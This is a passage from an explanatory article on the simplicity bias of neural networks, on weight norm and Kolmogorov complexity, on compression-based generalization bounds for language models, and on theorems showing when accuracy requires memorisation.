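With seven inputs, the neuron has a 1 in 128 chance of always outputting 0, while a function drawn uniformly from all possible functions has a 1 in 2^128 chance. A uniformly drawn function outputs 1 on between 47 and 81 of the 128 input combinations about 99.8% of the time, but the neuron does so only 27% of the time.

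A function with very few 1s in its truth table is simple because one can list them. Some functions with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, such as parity, are also simple. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues found that, among functions with the same number of 1s, the neuron is often more likely to compute the simple ones. The seven most probable functions with exactly 64 ones each copy one of the input bits. The researchers also proved that adding ReLU layers makes very unequal numbers of 0s and 1s even more likely, at least for infinitely wide layers.

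### How strong the bias has to be

There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so functions of complexity 100 outnumber those of complexity 50 by a factor of 2^50. If random weights produce each function with probability proportional to 2^(−K), they are as likely to give a function of complexity 100 as one of complexity 50. If the probability is instead proportional to 2^(−0.8K), each function of complexity 100 is 2^40 times less likely than one of complexity 50, so the more complex functions are, as a group, 2^10 = 1,024 times more likely.

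In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested how much this matters in networks with 7 input bits and ten layers of neurons with the tanh activation function, a smooth S-shaped curve. These networks' bias toward simple functions weakens as their random starting weights get larger. When the starting weights had a standard deviation of 1, all levels of complexity were about equally likely. When it was 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but there are so many complex functions that random weights usually produced one of them.

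They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 rows and tested them on the rest. For any 64 training rows, 2^64 functions fit, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the other rows. The networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors when the correct function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

A function that is wrong on a fraction e of all rows fits m random training rows with probability (1 − e)^m. Mingard, Rees and colleagues combined this with the probability that random weights give each level of complexity, and closely predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be. In this small system, training seems to produce the functions that fit the data in roughly the same proportions as random weights do.

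Handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs are too large for the same calculation, but the pattern was similar. Networks with larger starting weights or more layers made more errors on new images. Mingard, Rees and colleagues caution that the training method can add useful biases, which they think probably account for much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4.

### Which networks have the bias

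Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Neural Redshift* that neural networks' preference for simple functions comes from particular components and is not inherent to the networks. They gave many kinds of network random weights, ran each one on a grid of points and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern.

Networks of ReLU neurons produced simple patterns regardless of the number of layers or the size of the weights. With tanh or sine neurons, the patterns became far more complex as either increased. Adding neurons to a layer made no difference. Complexity fell with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and with layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard range. Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do, increased complexity.

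Teney, Hartmann and colleagues also built a network in which slow and fast variations contribute equally to the output. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. The network can be trained like any other, but they found it to be of no practical use because it has no bias towards simple or complex functions.

Networks in common use therefore favour simple functions partly because engineers kept the components that worked, though these components aren't the best for every task. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used training to find new activation functions for particular tasks. For images, the best ones were nearly identical to ReLU and a similar standard function. For several other tasks, ones that favour more complex functions did better.

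A bias towards simple functions doesn't stop a network from memorising. The image classifiers trained on random labels had ReLU neurons and still learned all 50,000 labels. The bias matters most on inputs where the training data leaves several answers possible.

### Small weights and short programs

Most training also includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a link between small weights and short programs. The proof applies to transformers that use the same layer repeatedly and whose weights are whole multiples of a fixed number, up to a maximum size.

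The norm of a network is a measure of the total size of its weights. If every nonzero weight is exactly one step in size, the norm in Musat's units is the number of nonzero weights. For a function with Kolmogorov complexity K, the smallest norm of any network that computes it gets closer and closer, in relative terms, to

K / log2(K)

as K increases.

A typical 20-bit function has a complexity K of about 2^20 bits, for which the formula gives 52,429. This matches Shannon's 2^n/n gates, for a similar reason. Most of the information is in the connections, and specifying each one takes about log2(K) bits, which is 20 here.

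Training needn't find the smallest norm, and no general method can always calculate it, because such a method would reveal K. But if a trained network has norm w, its function has a program of at most about w × log2(w) bits, which gives an upper bound on its complexity. Musat's preliminary results suggest that drawing weights at random from the usual distributions doesn't favour short programs the way minimising the norm does.

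If training could find the network with the shortest description, it would need little data to learn a simple rule. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, consider n random whole numbers up to N, each labelled as prime or not prime. They take the ReLU network with the shortest description among those that get every label right. Its probability of misclassifying a new number is at most a constant times ln(N)/n.

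Increasing N from a million to a trillion makes the truth table a million times longer but only doubles this bound. The constant depends on the length of a program that recognises primes, and may be large. Always answering "not prime" is right for 92% of the numbers up to a million, so the bound is informative only if n is much larger than (ln N)², which is about 190 when N is a million.

### Compressing language models

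Quantisation is the simplest way to shorten the description of an existing model. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, report that 3 to 4 bits per weight is a reasonable compromise between size and performance. Researchers have trained language models whose weights can take only three values and so need 1.58 bits each. But such a model is a different network, so its size isn't an upper bound on the description length of a model with ordinary weights.

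Quantising a model usually changes its function slightly, so the size of the quantised model is an upper bound on the length of an approximate description of the original function. A proof about the quantised model doesn't apply to the original unless it also bounds the difference between them.

A short description can also guarantee good performance on new data. Suppose a classifier has a description shorter than 1,000 bits and gets 7,000 random examples right. A particular classifier with an error rate of 10% would get them all right with probability 0.9^7,000, or about 2^(−1,064). Fewer than 2^1,000 classifiers have descriptions that short, so the chance that any of them with an error rate of 10% or more gets every example right is less than 2^(−64). This is the counting argument again, and it works as long as nobody adapts the description language to the examples.

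Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, used a version of this argument to get the first useful guarantees for language models. They trained a network with the architecture of GPT-2 and 124 million parameters, but adjusted only a short list of numbers. Fixed random matrices turned this list into changes to the weights, so the list and the random seed describe the whole model. They measured performance by the average number of bits needed to encode each token, where lower is better:

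| Model | Guaranteed bits per token | Measured on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |
| Trained normally | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Trained in compressed form | 12.12 | 10.53 |

The compressed model is guaranteed to do better than random guessing, but it often writes ungrammatical text. The normal model performs much better, but its guarantee is worthless because its weights contain far too many bits for the number of training documents. Compressed models with 354 to 849 million parameters had slightly better guarantees, of 11.95 to 12.10 bits per token. The guarantees got worse when Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, so the models had been using word order to predict text with few adjustable numbers.

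These bounds treat each document as a single example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) treats each token as an example instead. This gives a much larger sample, and useful bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Finzi and colleagues improved the token-based bounds and tested them on Pythia models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. In a typical case with 3 bits per weight, the loss on the training data is about 2.9 bits, and the average loss on new tokens is at most about 2.6 bits higher. Random guessing would give a loss of 15.6 bits. The bound applies to a quantised and slightly smoothed version of the model, and only to new tokens that follow contexts from the training data. Because it limits only the average loss, the model could still fail seriously on rare inputs.

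### Information in the learning curve

A model's learning curve gives another estimate of how much information the model contains. A sender and a receiver can start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the training text one token at a time, encoding each token with the current network's probabilities. Both networks train on that token before the next one is sent. By the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained model.

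Encoding the same text with the final model's probabilities would have taken fewer bits. The difference is an estimate of how much information the model has taken in from the text, and calculating it doesn't require the number of parameters. For example, if the average loss during training is 3.1 bits per token and the final model's loss is 2.9, the estimate for a billion tokens is about 200 million bits.

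For the Pythia models, Finzi and colleagues found that this estimate is about

600,000 × √P bits

where P is the number of parameters. A model with four times as many parameters therefore contains only about twice as much information, although it has also trained on four times as much text. The exponent of 0.5 is uncertain by about 0.1 either way. Finzi and colleagues expect the estimate to fall below 4 bits per weight at around 20 to 30 billion parameters, but the Pythia models have at most 12 billion.

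The estimate would be a true upper bound if the final model's probabilities gave the shortest possible encoding of the text. If a shorter encoding exists, the estimate may be too low. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the different approaches give the following sizes:

| Approach | Size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 16 GB | Upper bound on an exact description, apart from the code |
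| 4-bit weights | 4 GB | Upper bound on an approximate description |
| Learning curve formula | 6.7 GB | Estimated upper bound, if the model resembles Pythia |
| 3.6 bits per parameter | 3.6 GB | Random data that such a model can learn |

None of these figures is a lower bound on the length of the model's shortest description. The last one comes from lower bounds on how much small networks can store, and a model that has learned ordinary text may store much less.

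Compressed size can also fall during training. In 2024, Branton DeMoss and colleagues tracked it in small networks that first memorise their training examples and much later learn the rule behind them. They simplified the weights as far as they could without much effect on performance, then compressed them. The compressed size rose while the network memorised and fell as it learned the rule. It stayed high in networks that never learned the rule.

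Each compressed size is an upper bound, because a better method might find a shorter description. The fall in size is still good evidence that the final network is simpler, since the same method compresses it further while the number of parameters stays the same.

### Separating facts from rules

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Goodfire tried to separate memorised text from general abilities in a model's weights. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a given direction. Averaged over many texts, curvature is high in directions that many inputs depend on and close to zero in directions that matter only for one memorised passage.

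Removing the flattest directions made the models much worse at reciting memorised passages, but they could still reason from information in the prompt. They also got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts. Arithmetic follows short rules, so the flat directions contain more than incompressible facts. The method doesn't show how many bits the memorised passages take up.

Epiplexity, a measure that Marc Finzi and others proposed in 2026, separates structure from randomness for an observer with limited computing time. A two-part description of the data consists of a program that assigns probabilities within the time limit and the data encoded with those probabilities. Epiplexity is the length of the program in the shortest such description.

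A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because the program only has to specify that heads and tails are equally likely. The output of a pseudorandom generator with a new random key also has almost no epiplexity if the observer doesn't have time to work out the key. The two cases differ greatly in Kolmogorov complexity, since only the generator's output has a short description.

Epiplexity leaves out noise that a model can't learn, but it doesn't separate rules from memorised facts. One way to estimate it uses the learning curve. Suppose the training data repeats the same million random yes-or-no answers until the model knows them all. The loss on each answer falls from one bit to zero, so the answers add at least a million bits to the estimate. These bits count as structure, just as the bits of a rule do.

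### When accuracy requires memorising

In 2020, Vitaly Feldman proved that on some tasks a learner must memorise individual examples to be as accurate as possible. Suppose there are a million equally common kinds of object, and a coin toss decides the correct yes-or-no answer for each kind. In a training set of a million random examples, about 26% of the kinds appear more than once, 37% appear once and 37% don't appear.

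A learner that remembers every answer it has seen and guesses the rest is right on about 82% of new examples. If it ignores the kinds it saw only once, it is right on 63%. In Feldman's theorem, the kinds aren't equally common and the learner doesn't know their frequencies. Some examples that appear once belong to kinds that will come up again, while others are outliers almost useless to remember. The learner can't tell them apart, so the most accurate strategy is to memorise both.

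In the same example, the chance that a new object belongs to an unseen kind is 37%, which is also the share of training examples whose kind appears only once. The two are generally close, so we can estimate the chance of meeting an unseen kind by counting the kinds that appear once, even though we can't count the missing ones. In 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues used this relationship to estimate how often language models get arbitrary facts wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model straight from its initial training to give false answers for at least about 20% of birthdays.

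This is a lower bound on errors, not on the number of bits in the model. It also depends on the model answering even when it hasn't learned the fact, so a model can avoid the errors by outputting "I don't know". But the bound gives a way to estimate, one type of fact at a time, what share of realistic questions depends on facts that no rule could supply.

In 2021, Gavin Brown and colleagues proved the stronger result that, on some tasks, an accurate learner must store nearly all the information in many of its training examples, even though most of that information turns out to be irrelevant. In one such task, each example is a long string of bits that belongs to a group. Strings in the same group share the values of certain bits, and their other bits are random. A single string doesn't reveal which bits are shared, so a learner that has seen only one member of a group must store almost the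 whole string to recognise the next member reliably.

The information the learner must store therefore grows with the number of examples multiplied by their length, whatever the training method or type of model. This is a lower bound for tasks that the researchers designed, averaged over random versions of each task. It doesn't give a figure for any particular language model.

A developer could get such a figure by adding random codes to the training data, as Tan and colleagues did with their two-digit secrets. If a model can later complete 10,000 codes of 50 random bits each, its weights almost certainly contain about 500,000 bits that no rule could replace. That figure doesn't include anything else the model has learned.
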